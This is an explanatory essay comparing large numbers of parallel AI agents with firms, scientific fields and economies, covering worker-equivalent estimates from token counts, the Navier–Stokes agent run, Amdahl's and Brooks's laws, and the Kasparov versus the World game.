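# Comparing many parallel AIs with firms, scientific communities and economies

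## What does it mean to compare many AIs with an organisation?

Forecasters who want to know what a very large number of AIs could do together often compare them with a human organisation, such as a research firm, a scientific community or a whole economy. They do this because economists and historians have long studied firms and sciences, while nobody has watched a million capable AIs work together for a decade. If a million AIs are like a million researchers in the relevant ways, the record of human research is evidence about what to expect from them. Whether they are alike in those ways is hard to judge, and it depends on more than how many AIs there are.

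A *model* is a trained AI program. In practice it is a very large file of numbers, fixed once training ends, that computers use to turn an input into an output. An *instance* is one running copy of the model, with its own working context, which is the text and files available to it at that moment. A company with enough computers can run thousands of instances of one model at once. They start out identical and begin to differ as they read different things. An instance becomes an *agent* when it takes actions and uses tools over many steps to finish a task, for example by running code or searching the web. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are pieces about the size of a short word. Each token takes computing power to process, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of how much thinking has been done.

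Suppose a laboratory can use a million tokens on one problem. It can give them all to one instance or give ten instances a hundred thousand each. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) calls the first option "scaling up" and the second "scaling out". The single run is serial, so each step can build on every earlier one. The ten shorter runs are parallel and finish in about a tenth of the time, but no instance has access to the others' findings unless somebody arranges for them to exchange messages, and somebody must combine the ten answers into one. *Coordination* means dividing the work, sharing information and keeping everyone working toward a common aim.

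A team of AIs may do well because its members cooperate or merely because there are several of them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) compares a team of communicating agents with a single agent that must use as many tokens as the large team. It also runs eight agents that never communicate, then has the same model read their eight answers and submit one. This second comparison is needed to distinguish the effect of cooperation from the effect of having several agents.

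### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three kinds of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and much of the later writing relies on it. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and thinks qualitatively better, so it can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot.

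Bostrom thought that any of these forms could eventually build the others, and so would have the same "indirect reach", but that they differ in what they can do well directly. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, the collective form does best on tasks that can be split among many minds working in parallel. It also has communication overhead that a single fast mind avoids, and it cannot produce any one item as quickly. In the guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would.

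Extra speed can usually replace extra workers more easily than extra workers can replace speed. One worker at ten times normal speed can do ten people's jobs in turn and finish when they would have finished, but ten people at normal speed usually cannot do one person's job in a tenth of the time. One apparent advantage of groups is that their members know different things and approach a problem differently. *Superintelligence 5* discounts this advantage because a fast mind could try varied approaches one after another, which is a fair argument if the mind already knows those approaches.

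The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers can use extra computing power for faster sequential thinking, more thinking in parallel, or both. Human organisations can increase only parallel thinking. Any comparison between AIs and organisations therefore has to separate the number of AIs from their *serial speed*, the rate at which one unbroken line of work advances relative to a human doing the same work.

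### Firm, science, economy

People compare many AIs with groups of different sizes to make different points. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) use the firm in *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic theory paper also from Google DeepMind. In their model, a firm can rent any number of AI copies at the price of the computing power, and they study how output per worker changes as the group grows. They separate competence, which raises output at every size, from coordination, which determines whether output per worker rises or falls as the firm grows.

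People compare many AIs with the scientific community when they ask how hard a problem many minds could solve together. Genewein and colleagues, for example, measure superintelligence against whole specialised research fields. The comparison with the economy is for asking what happens when able labour becomes abundant everywhere at once. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, refers to this scale with his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

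Whatever the size, the argument has the same skeleton:

1. A human group of a known size got a known result in a known time.
2. Some number of AI instances can each do what one member of that group did.
3. So that number of instances would get the same result in the same time, or sooner if they run faster.

The conclusion needs a further premise besides the two above. A laboratory of five hundred people gets its results partly from what each person can do and partly from the relations between them: who knows what, who checks whose work, how fast a discovery spreads, and who decides when two groups disagree. The missing premise is that these relations also hold among the AI instances, or that something at least as good replaces them.

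That premise can fail in either direction. Imas and colleagues give reasons to expect copies to do better than people. Employees pass on their work in summaries that lose information, and they have their own careers to look after, whereas copies of a model could hand over their complete working state and pursue a common objective. Imas and colleagues also give a reason to expect copies to do worse. A firm can combine people with different strengths, but copies of one model all have the same strengths and gaps. In the paper's model, a well-chosen team of humans can beat AI copies that are each more capable than the average human, so headcount and average ability are not enough to predict which group will do better.

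### Organisations as a yardstick

An organisation can also serve simply as a benchmark for an AI's results. This use does not assume that the AI works like the organisation internally.

Genewein and colleagues use the comparison with an organisation to define artificial superintelligence. Their definition requires a system that, on virtually all tasks, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. The system should also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". With twenty thousand experts, that means matching 200,000 person-years of expert work in a year or less. The experts may use only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because better tools make humans more capable, and without a cut-off the hypothetical experts could spend their decade building a superintelligence to do the task for them.

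Genewein and colleagues use "collective" to mean the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, with members drawn from the entire human population, whether through its best individual or through a group of ideal size. This is a higher bar than the performance of a big company, since real companies lose a good deal to meetings, rivalry and misunderstanding, and the standard excludes those losses. It doesn't specify the form of the AI being compared, and what they call a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances.

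*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Richard Ngo, 2023) compares AI systems with humans along two dimensions, how long the humans have and how many of them work together. A *t-AGI* outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time *t* to spend. A one-minute AGI would have to outperform them at answering questions about a short passage, and a one-month AGI at writing a large piece of software or making a scientific discovery. A *(t,n)-AGI* outperforms any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which outperforms all of humanity working together for a year. The *n* counts only humans. Ngo sets aside the number of AI copies because he expects that a system that can do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power to do it.

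In this notation DeepMind's bar is near (10 years, 20,000). Ngo's bar allows the humans forty thousand times as many person-years but a tenth of the calendar time. Which bar is higher depends on how well long projects can be divided. If every long project splits into pieces that separate people can do at once, eight billion people in a year can do anything that twenty thousand can do in ten, and Ngo's bar is far higher. If some projects have a long *critical path*, a chain of steps that people must do one after another, not even all of humanity could finish them in a year. An AI could then beat humanity's one-year effort without matching what a small field achieves in ten.

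Ngo writes that projects taking people much longer than a year, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, "can almost always be decomposed" into subtasks that do not need the full context. A commenter under the post disagreed from experience. He had spent a month or two on the early design of a new kind of lidar, a laser sensor, and by the end could see at once how changing one part would affect all the others. The valuable work was slowly building that understanding in one person's head. Ngo answered that his framework already counts this as a one-month task, which is true, but it does not show that thirty people could have done it in a day. The disagreement matters because the case for measuring a group of AIs by its headcount depends on how well the work can be split.

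### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Some people hold that corporations are superintelligent, and that superintelligence has therefore existed for a long time. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, sets out this claim in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* before testing it. On this view, a corporation can reason about the world in general, outperforms individual humans at many cognitive tasks, and has goals that are not those of humanity as a whole. Some people who accept this want much tighter control of corporations, while others conclude that misaligned superintelligence cannot be so bad, since the world has lived with it and grown rich.

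AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys some experimental evidence that groups think better than individuals. In a 1932 study, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did, apparently in part because members caught each other's mistakes. On the hardest problems, most of the suggestions a group rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. But in a 1952 study with puzzles like the game of twenty questions, groups of two and of four both beat individuals, and the fours did no better than the pairs. These experiments tested only small groups, so they are weak evidence about a corporation of a hundred thousand people.

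Critics reply that how far an organisation can outperform its best member depends on the task. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, compares designing aircraft with playing the board game Go. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts of it. But a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have done little more than choose its best player. A corporation also doesn't think faster than its staff. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the example that no number of people will ever write an operating system in one minute.

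Miles borrows two terms from computer networking. *Throughput* is how much a system handles in a given time, and *latency* is how long one thing takes to get through it. A disk sent by post has very high throughput but also very high latency. Corporations are similar, because adding people increases the work done per month but cannot make the response time shorter than that of the slowest person in the chain.

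Miles built a toy model of how a group's size affects the quality of its best idea. Each person proposes one idea, with a quality drawn from a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the group keeps the best. He reports an average best idea of about 107 for two people, 125 for a hundred and 135 for a thousand. Those figures look too low for the spread he gives; the standard formula for the best of *n* independent draws gives about 111, 150 and 165. The corrected figures still support his point that returns diminish as the group grows. Going from one person to a hundred adds 50 points, going from a hundred to a thousand adds only 15 more, and seven billion people would reach about 228.

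Miles acknowledges that the model also overstates how well groups perform. It treats people's ideas as independent when they are not, and it assumes that the group recognises the best idea when it sees it. He gives the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators took the move for a mistake, but it turned out to be pretty much the winning move. A committee of strong human players would almost certainly have voted it down.

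Corporations seem to be superhuman in breadth and throughput but not in speed. This does not settle much about AI, because corporations are limited in speed by slow human brains. Arbital itself lists faster serial thinking and perfectly coordinated copies among the ways a superintelligent machine could differ from a company. The narrower question that still applies to AI is whether adding more minds of a given ability can make up for the lack of a better one.

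### Kasparov against the World

Both Arbital and Miles base part of their argument on a chess game. From June to October 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played White against anyone who joined over the internet. Each side had a day per move, and his opponents, the World Team, chose their moves by vote. Microsoft, which ran the event, counted more than 50,000 voters. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

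The critics conclude that fifty thousand people together could not match one Kasparov, but Michael Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, draws almost the opposite lesson from the same game. The average voter was vastly weaker than Kasparov, and the team argued in public, where he could read its plans. Yet Kasparov said he often could not tell who was winning until after move 51. Nielsen gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was one of the team's four official advisers, though not the highest rated. She gathered the best ideas from the forum and from grandmasters, and kept a public *analysis tree*, a branching record of possible moves and the known replies to them. The World played her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50.

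The tree is relevant to parallel work because it let many people share a decision that looks indivisible. Each person could examine a branch and write down the refutation, so that nobody else had to examine the same branch.

Commenters under Nielsen's essay were less impressed by the crowd. One of them, a tournament player, argued that Krush and the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman did the real work, and that the thousands of others mattered only because they followed good advice. He put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above Krush and about 150 above Khalifman. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 150 points lower would score about 30 per cent on average, counting a draw as half a point. A close game against a team that included Khalifman is therefore not very surprising, especially with a whole day per move, which in the commenter's experience greatly narrows the gap between strong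 and weak players.

The World team's loss doesn't clearly support either side. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes a core of 10 to 20 regular analysts among roughly 5,000 voters, of whom 90 to 95 per cent saw only the advisers' recommendations. Peter Marko was the team's volunteer editor, so this is an insider's account. On move 51, an inferior move narrowly won the vote amid plausible claims of ballot-stuffing. On move 52, the voters passed over the analysts' choice. On move 58, an email arrived late, Krush's recommendation never went up on the site, and the voters picked a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. Those were failures to get good analysis into the decision. But the game had been theoretically lost since move 54, and the reply that would probably have drawn was found only in analysis after the game.

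Newer games have weakened the critics' example. In spring 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, played 143,000 people on Chess.com in a variant that shuffles the starting position, and the crowd drew. It had five coaches, and its members posted more than 30,000 forum comments. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that 35 per cent voted on move five for a move that would have lost a piece, and that it fell only 700 votes short. Size alone does not explain the result. Paul lists other games of this kind in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*: Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 opponents in 2024, and Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014, although an earlier one had held him to a draw in 2002, when he was eleven.

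## How many human workers is a large AI deployment worth?

Anyone who wants to compare a set of AIs with a firm or a scientific field has to put a human number on the set first. The usual unit is the *worker-equivalent*, the amount of AI output taken to match one person working full time. Counting instances gives a poor answer, because some run many times faster than others, so recent estimates mostly count tokens. The calculation divides the rate at which a fleet of computers generates tokens by the rate attributed to a human thinker, then corrects for working hours:

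worker-equivalents = (*T* ÷ *h*) × (*A* ÷ *H*)

*T* is the number of tokens the whole fleet produces per second, and *h* is the equivalent number for one person thinking. *A* is the number of hours the computers run per year, and *H* is the number of hours a person works per year. The first bracket gives the number of people who would have to think simultaneously to match the fleet's output. The second adjusts for the computers running more hours than a person works. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time job takes about 2,000 of them, so running the computers around the clock multiplies the count by about 4.4.

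For a single project, the equivalent in worker-years is simply the total tokens divided by what one person would get through in a working year, which is *h* times 7.2 million seconds. Companies can measure their own *T*, and outsiders can estimate it. The human rate, *h*, is much less certain because people do not think in tokens.

### Four thousand years in 88 hours

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the effort took roughly 10,000 agents running at once, 88 hours and 130 billion output tokens. In *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel equated those tokens to 4,000 years of one person thinking full time.

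Patel did not state the token rate he assumed for a human, but it follows from his answer. Dividing 130 billion tokens by 4,000 years gives 32.5 million a year, or about 4.5 per second of working time. At the common estimate of three words for every four tokens, that is about 200 words a minute, a little faster than most people talk.

The 4,000 years reflects both the number of agents and their speed. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 work-years of 2,000 hours. Each agent averaged about 41 tokens a second, roughly nine times Patel's human rate, which turns the 440 years into about 4,000. The 880,000 is probably too high, since OpenAI moved agents onto the problem during the run. If the true figure is lower, each agent was faster on average, and the 4,000 years stays the same.

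An agent that ran for the full 88 hours at nine times human speed did about 800 hours of thinking, or five months of full-time work. The deployment was therefore more like 10,000 people working for five months than one person working for 4,000 years. The two would be equal only if the problem could be divided perfectly.

The answer also depends heavily on the rate assumed for humans. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, gives speeds of about 160 words a minute for speaking and about 300 for reading. For thinking, he cites a study that found 380 words a minute when counting the fragments in which people think, and about 4,200 when those fragments are expanded into full sentences. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, puts human thought at ten words a second, or 600 a minute.

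| Basis for the human rate | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Work-years in 130 billion tokens | Speed of each agent against a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 160 | 3.6 | 5,100 | 12 times |
| Patel's implied rate | 200 | 4.5 | 4,000 | 9 times |
| Reading | 300 | 6.7 | 2,700 | 6 times |
| Thinking, in flashes | 380 | 8.4 | 2,100 | 5 times |
| *AI 2027* | 600 | 13 | 1,350 | 3 times |
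| Thinking, in full sentences | 4,200 | 93 | 190 | 0.4 times |

Steinhardt chose 380 because most of the measurements fall between 300 and 400, and several later estimates use the same figure, but the formula does not require this value. The agents in the bottom row thought at less than half the speed of a person.

### Earlier counts of copies

Older estimates started from computing power. The reasoning was that training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains one already owns enough computers to run many copies. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 elementary calculations and that running it would take 10^14 a second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, about 300 million years,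 or several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. These are calendar years, so if each copy worked at human speed without stopping, the total would exceed a billion work-years.

Steinhardt applied the same logic a year later but counted tokens. The computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could have generated about 3,400 years of human-speed thought. For a 2030 model, he projected 1.8 million years, with a likely range of 400,000 to 10 million. He expected copies to run at five times human speed, so 1.8 million of them could each do a year of human work in 2.4 months. His total is far below Karnofsky's, largely because he assumed a training run a hundred times smaller.

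In *AI 2027*, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of its model in March 2027, which the scenario equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. By September the company has 300,000 copies of a better model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Multiplying these figures gives the equivalent of 15 million people thinking at once, or roughly 66 million full-time workers after adjusting for the copies' longer hours. However, the 200,000 copies in March make the company's progress on algorithms only four times as fast, because coding is only part of the work.

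A company can also trade copies for speed on the same chips. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) calculates both extremes for 1,000 chips of a kind he expects in 2027. With their memory full, the chips would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. Arranged for speed, with ten chips to each running model, they would serve 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The fast arrangement generates a fifteenth as many tokens in total, so by the formula it is worth a fifteenth as many workers. But it would also finish a long chain of reasoning thirty times faster, and this advantage is not included in the formula.

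Steinhardt's rule of thumb is that making a model *k*² times faster cuts its total output by a factor of *k*. Going from five times human speed to 125 times is a 25-fold increase, so *k* is 5 and total output falls to a fifth. He concludes that a fifth as many copies, or 360,000, could run at the higher speed, but this seems to be a slip. Each copy would also do 25 times as much work, so by his rule the number of copies would fall by a factor of 125, from 1.8 million to 14,400.

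### How many could companies run now?

The most careful public estimate for one company is Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs and growth, estimated *T* in two ways. The first was based on OpenAI's chips for running models, which were equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Given a guess at the size of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, those chips could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on usage of about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers, that came to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

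A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would match about 80 million workers. Epoch AI did not trust this estimate because it assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one. It also looked at how many tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks from METR, which times people and AIs on the same work. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full workday. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would match 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

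Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's, a method similar to Karnofsky's, gives about 100,000 workers. This is about one-seventieth of the median estimate for the same chips.

The October 2025 figure is now out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on computing is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If OpenAI's head count had grown as fast as its spending, it would have risen from 7 million to about 20 million by the autumn of 2026. This is a rough guess, because newer chips do more per dollar and newer models may need more or less computation per token.

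Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens a second the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40 per cent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a capable Chinese open model. They could generate 20 billion for short requests, but only 500 million for requests typical of heavy work by agents, where the model has to take in 128,000 tokens before it writes anything. At a human rate of 380 words a minute, the formula gives about 10 billion full-time workers for short requests, more than the number of people alive, and 260 million for long ones. If GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks is the yardstick instead, the 260 million falls to between 8 million and 80 million. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

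Other current estimates are rougher. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a leading model could run millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed, equivalent to at least tens of millions of human-speed workers. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), on the personal website 01.me, estimates 6.8 million for the entire world. This is close to Epoch AI's 7 million for one company only by coincidence, since each of 01.me's workers generates 100 tokens a second, about twelve times the human thinking rate Epoch AI used.

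Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly gains in hardware, investment and algorithms, and find that effective computing power grows roughly tenfold a year. Ten years of that growth would allow 10 billion instances for every one running today. They add that better models may each need much more computing power, and that companies may use much of the increase for something other than running models.

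A company also uses far fewer agents for its own research than it could run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts hours, so its measure doesn't depend on a human thinking rate. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its human staff. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the staff. In 2025, Epoch AI guessed that all the frontier laboratories together employed around 10,000 people. Even if OpenAI had that many researchers, its agents would work only 31,000 workdays a day, a small fraction of the 7 million figure. Most of the tokens in that larger figure go to answering customers.

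### What a token count leaves out

On METR's hour-long tasks, GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person thinking at 380 words a minute would use in an hour. Token use also varies between models. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 52 (42.6 per cent) with 5.1 million output tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 53 (43.4 per cent) with 21.5 million. By the token formula, Opus did about four times as much work as Astra, although it passed only one more task.

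If each token in the Navier–Stokes run had represented as much human work as a GPT-5 token did on METR's tasks, 130 billion of them would equal 65 to 650 work-years. This estimate isn't necessarily better than 4,000, because the model was much newer than GPT-5 and the work was mathematics instead of software. No human had solved the problem, so neither estimate can be checked against the time a human took.

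The same uncertainty affects the estimated price of a year of mathematical thought. The programmer Simon Willison worked out that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried that week would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. At those prices, a year would cost about $1,600 using Patel's conversion and $10,000 to $100,000 using the METR one. OpenAI's true cost for its unreleased model is unknown.

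The count also omits human supervision. OpenAI found that over half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs a researcher to step in partway through is not equivalent to a full worker, and the researcher's time should be subtracted from the total.

AI skills are uneven, which an average hides. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers covers only tasks that AIs can already do, and Epoch points out that AIs cannot do some other tasks however much computing power they use. On those tasks, the 7 million could not replace even one person. On others, the estimate is too low. For example, GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would use thinking about it. Steinhardt advised imagining a "sped-up worker" with an odd set of skills rather than a sped-up human.

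People also get better at a job as they do it. A new employee may start slowly and become the person everyone asks within a year, while a model with fixed weights can carry forward only what is in its working context or in notes. A head count leaves out this difference. Learning on the job could eventually favour the AIs, since developers could pool what all the copies learn and update every copy at once. Steinhardt calculated that a million copies learning at human speed would gather about 2,500 years of experience a day.

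Finally, running models is only one use for computing power. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI uses about 44 per cent of its computing power to run models and the rest for training and experiments. Dean expects a leading company in 2027 to use only 6 per cent to run AI researchers, 35 per cent for the experiments those researchers design and 20 per cent to generate training data. Dividing the company's total computing power by the amount one AI researcher needs would therefore overstate its research staff about sixteenfold. The company could not solve this by using all its computing power to run researchers, because they would have none left for their experiments.

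### Counting finished work

The alternative is to give AIs jobs that people have been paid to do and count how many they complete. The Remote Labor Index does this with 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total and drawn from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each AI's result with a paid professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

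When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, written by the index's makers, reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

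The 41.3 per cent success rate applies to projects, not workers, so it can't be used to convert 7 million digital workers into 2.9 million human ones. Every copy with enough tokens is useful on a project that Fable 5.2 can finish, but even a million copies add little on one that it reliably gets wrong. How much labour the 41.3 per cent rate saves depends on whether the client can tell in advance which projects will succeed. If failures cluster in recognisable kinds of work, the client can hand over the rest without checking it. Otherwise, someone has to check every delivery and redo more than half of them.

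The index's projects average $600 each, so it provides little evidence about work that occupies a team for a year. It also doesn't measure how many workers' time a fleet could replace. That would require the number of tokens and the hours of human work behind each finished project. But the index does reflect improvements in what agents can do, which token counts don't. The share of its projects that the best agent could finish rose more than sixteenfold between October 2025 and November 2026, while a fleet that generated the same number of tokens in both months would get the same head count.

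## How much does each extra parallel worker add?

A count of worker-equivalents doesn't reflect how far the work can be divided. The simplest way to see how much this matters is to imagine adding more and more workers to one project of fixed size.

### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s some computer designers thought that computers could get much faster only by using many processors together. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, disagreed. He estimated that about 40 per cent of the instructions a computer executed were "housekeeping", such as managing data, and that this work had to run in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve this work, but probably not cut it to a third. Even with that reduction, he concluded, a machine with many processors could run at most five to seven times as fast as a machine with one.

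His paper has no equations, but engineers later turned the argument into a formula called Amdahl's law. Suppose one worker would finish a project in one unit of time, and that *n* workers can split a share *p* of the work perfectly. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as it did before, while the divisible share now takes *p*/*n*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

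As *n* grows, *p*/*n* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*), the limit given in UMSL's course notes *Moore's Law*.

If 95 per cent of a project can be split, ten workers finish it 6.9 times as fast as one, and a hundred workers 16.8 times as fast. Ten thousand workers finish it 19.96 times as fast, and no number of workers can make it 20 times as fast. Going from 100 workers to 10,000 therefore increases the speed by less than a fifth. For 10,000 workers to be even 5,000 times as fast as one, no more than about one part in 10,000 of the work can be sequential.

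The law assumes that the project stays the same size, but people with more workers often take on more work. Justin Rattner of Intel wrote in a note printed with a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper that the sequential part becomes negligible when the problem grows with the machine. Suppose a job starts with one hour of sequential preparation, after which each of 10,000 workers has 19 hours of separate work. They finish in 20 hours. One worker would need 190,001 hours, so the speed-up is about 9,500.

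Large numbers of AIs are therefore well suited to working on many separate problems. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch run in which OpenAI's system generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. In such a batch, agents working on one problem don't speed up the solution of another.

### The critical path and Brooks's law

Amdahl's formula divides work into a part that splits perfectly and a part that does not split at all. Real projects consist of tasks, many of which have to wait for others. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, sets the earliest possible finishing date.

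Suppose a product takes four weeks to design, its three parts take ten, six and five weeks to build, and fitting them together takes three more. One worker would need 28 weeks. Three workers, each building one part, would need 17, because the critical path runs through the design, the ten-week part and the fitting. A fourth worker helps only if the ten-week part can be divided. Speeding up either of the other parts would not change the finishing date.

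Extra workers can also slow a project down. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Programmers call this Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the project from people already busy with it, somebody has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

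The number of possible communication links grows much faster than the number of people. Each of *n* people has *n* − 1 colleagues, and counting every pair once gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Ten people have 45 links, a thousand have 499,500, and ten thousand have nearly 50 million.

Time spent communicating can cancel the value of extra workers, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair of teammates spends half an hour of it communicating. Each member of a team of *n* then has 40 − (*n* − 1)/2 hours left for other work. The team's total output peaks at about 40 people, who together do about as much as 20 people who didn't need to communicate. With 81 people, communication fills the entire week.

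Organisations use hierarchy to reduce the number of links between people. If a thousand people form teams of ten, and everyone in a team talks to everyone else in it, the teams contain 4,500 links. Arranging the hundred team leaders in ten groups of ten adds 450 links, and connecting the ten group heads adds another 45. The total is 4,995, a hundredth of the 499,500 links needed if all thousand people talked to each other.

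Hierarchy works when most of the people who need to talk are on the same team. When a change to one part affects a distant part, a message between two engineers may have to pass through four managers, each of whom summarises it. A project whose parts all affect each other gains little from hierarchy, because it needs the direct links that hierarchy removes.

A shared record, like the World Team's analysis tree in its game against Kasparov, also reduces the number of communication links between workers. But if every worker has to read everything the others write, total reading still grows with roughly the square of the number of workers.

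Adding an AI agent to a project should be easier in some ways than adding a person. A new instance can read the project's notes in minutes, so it needs much less of its colleagues' time than a new employee does. The notes still take up part of its working context, and somebody still has to decide how to divide the work.

### More workers or faster workers

Amdahl's law gives every worker the same speed. AIs can differ from people in both number and serial speed, and these affect different parts of a project. Let *e* be the share of the original time spent on experiments of fixed duration that people must run in sequence, *c* the share spent on sequential thinking, and *d* the share spent on thinking that workers can divide. With *n* workers who each think *k* times as fast as a person, the project takes

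time = *e* + *c*/*k* + *d*/(*kn*)

Extra workers shorten only the last term, while faster thinking shortens the last two. Neither changes *e*. For example, a drug trial that follows patients for a year takes a year, no matter how many researchers are waiting for the results or how fast they think.

Suppose one person's time on a hypothetical project is 5 per cent experiments of fixed length, 15 per cent sequential thinking and 80 per cent divisible thinking. Ten thousand workers at human speed would finish it five times as fast as that person. A single worker at ten times human speed would finish it sooner, 6.9 times as fast, and ten thousand such workers would finish it 15.4 times as fast. Adding more workers or making them faster could not raise the gain above 20 times, because the experiments would still take the same time.

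More workers can sometimes reduce *e* by changing the plan. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI researchers could reuse existing data and direct people to run more experiments in parallel. Running ten experiments at once saves time if the researchers would otherwise have run them one by one, but not if they need the first result to design the second.

Companies run thousands of agents because this lets them use more computing power without a longer wait. Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher, told Patel that models answer better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. He said that running many agents is less efficient, because no single agent has all the context.

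Patel's conversion equates OpenAI's 88-hour Navier–Stokes run to 4,000 years of human thinking in total, but only about five months for any one agent. Agents could pass an argument to one another, but the whole chain still had to fit into 88 hours. If the conversion is right, the run's longest chain of new reasoning was equivalent to at most about five months of human thinking, though it could start from everything the model had already learned.

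Patel was surprised that the run did not have a bigger *parallelisation penalty*, the output lost when many workers do a job at once instead of fewer doing it for longer. But we can't work out the size of the penalty from a single successful run, because we don't know whether all 10,000 agents were needed. If 1,000 agents would have found the solution in the same 88 hours, nine-tenths of the effort was redundant, and 400 years would be a fairer measure of the thinking required. Brown said that there isn't very good science on multi-agent systems at this scale.

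### From one project to a whole field

A scientific field has no fixed list of tasks, so nobody can draw its critical path. Economists describe fields with an *idea production function*, an equation that relates the rate of discovery to the number of researchers. The usual version comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^φ

*A* is the level of technology, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The *parallelisation exponent* λ determines how much extra researchers add at a given moment. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. When λ is below 1, it less than doubles the rate, mainly because some researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

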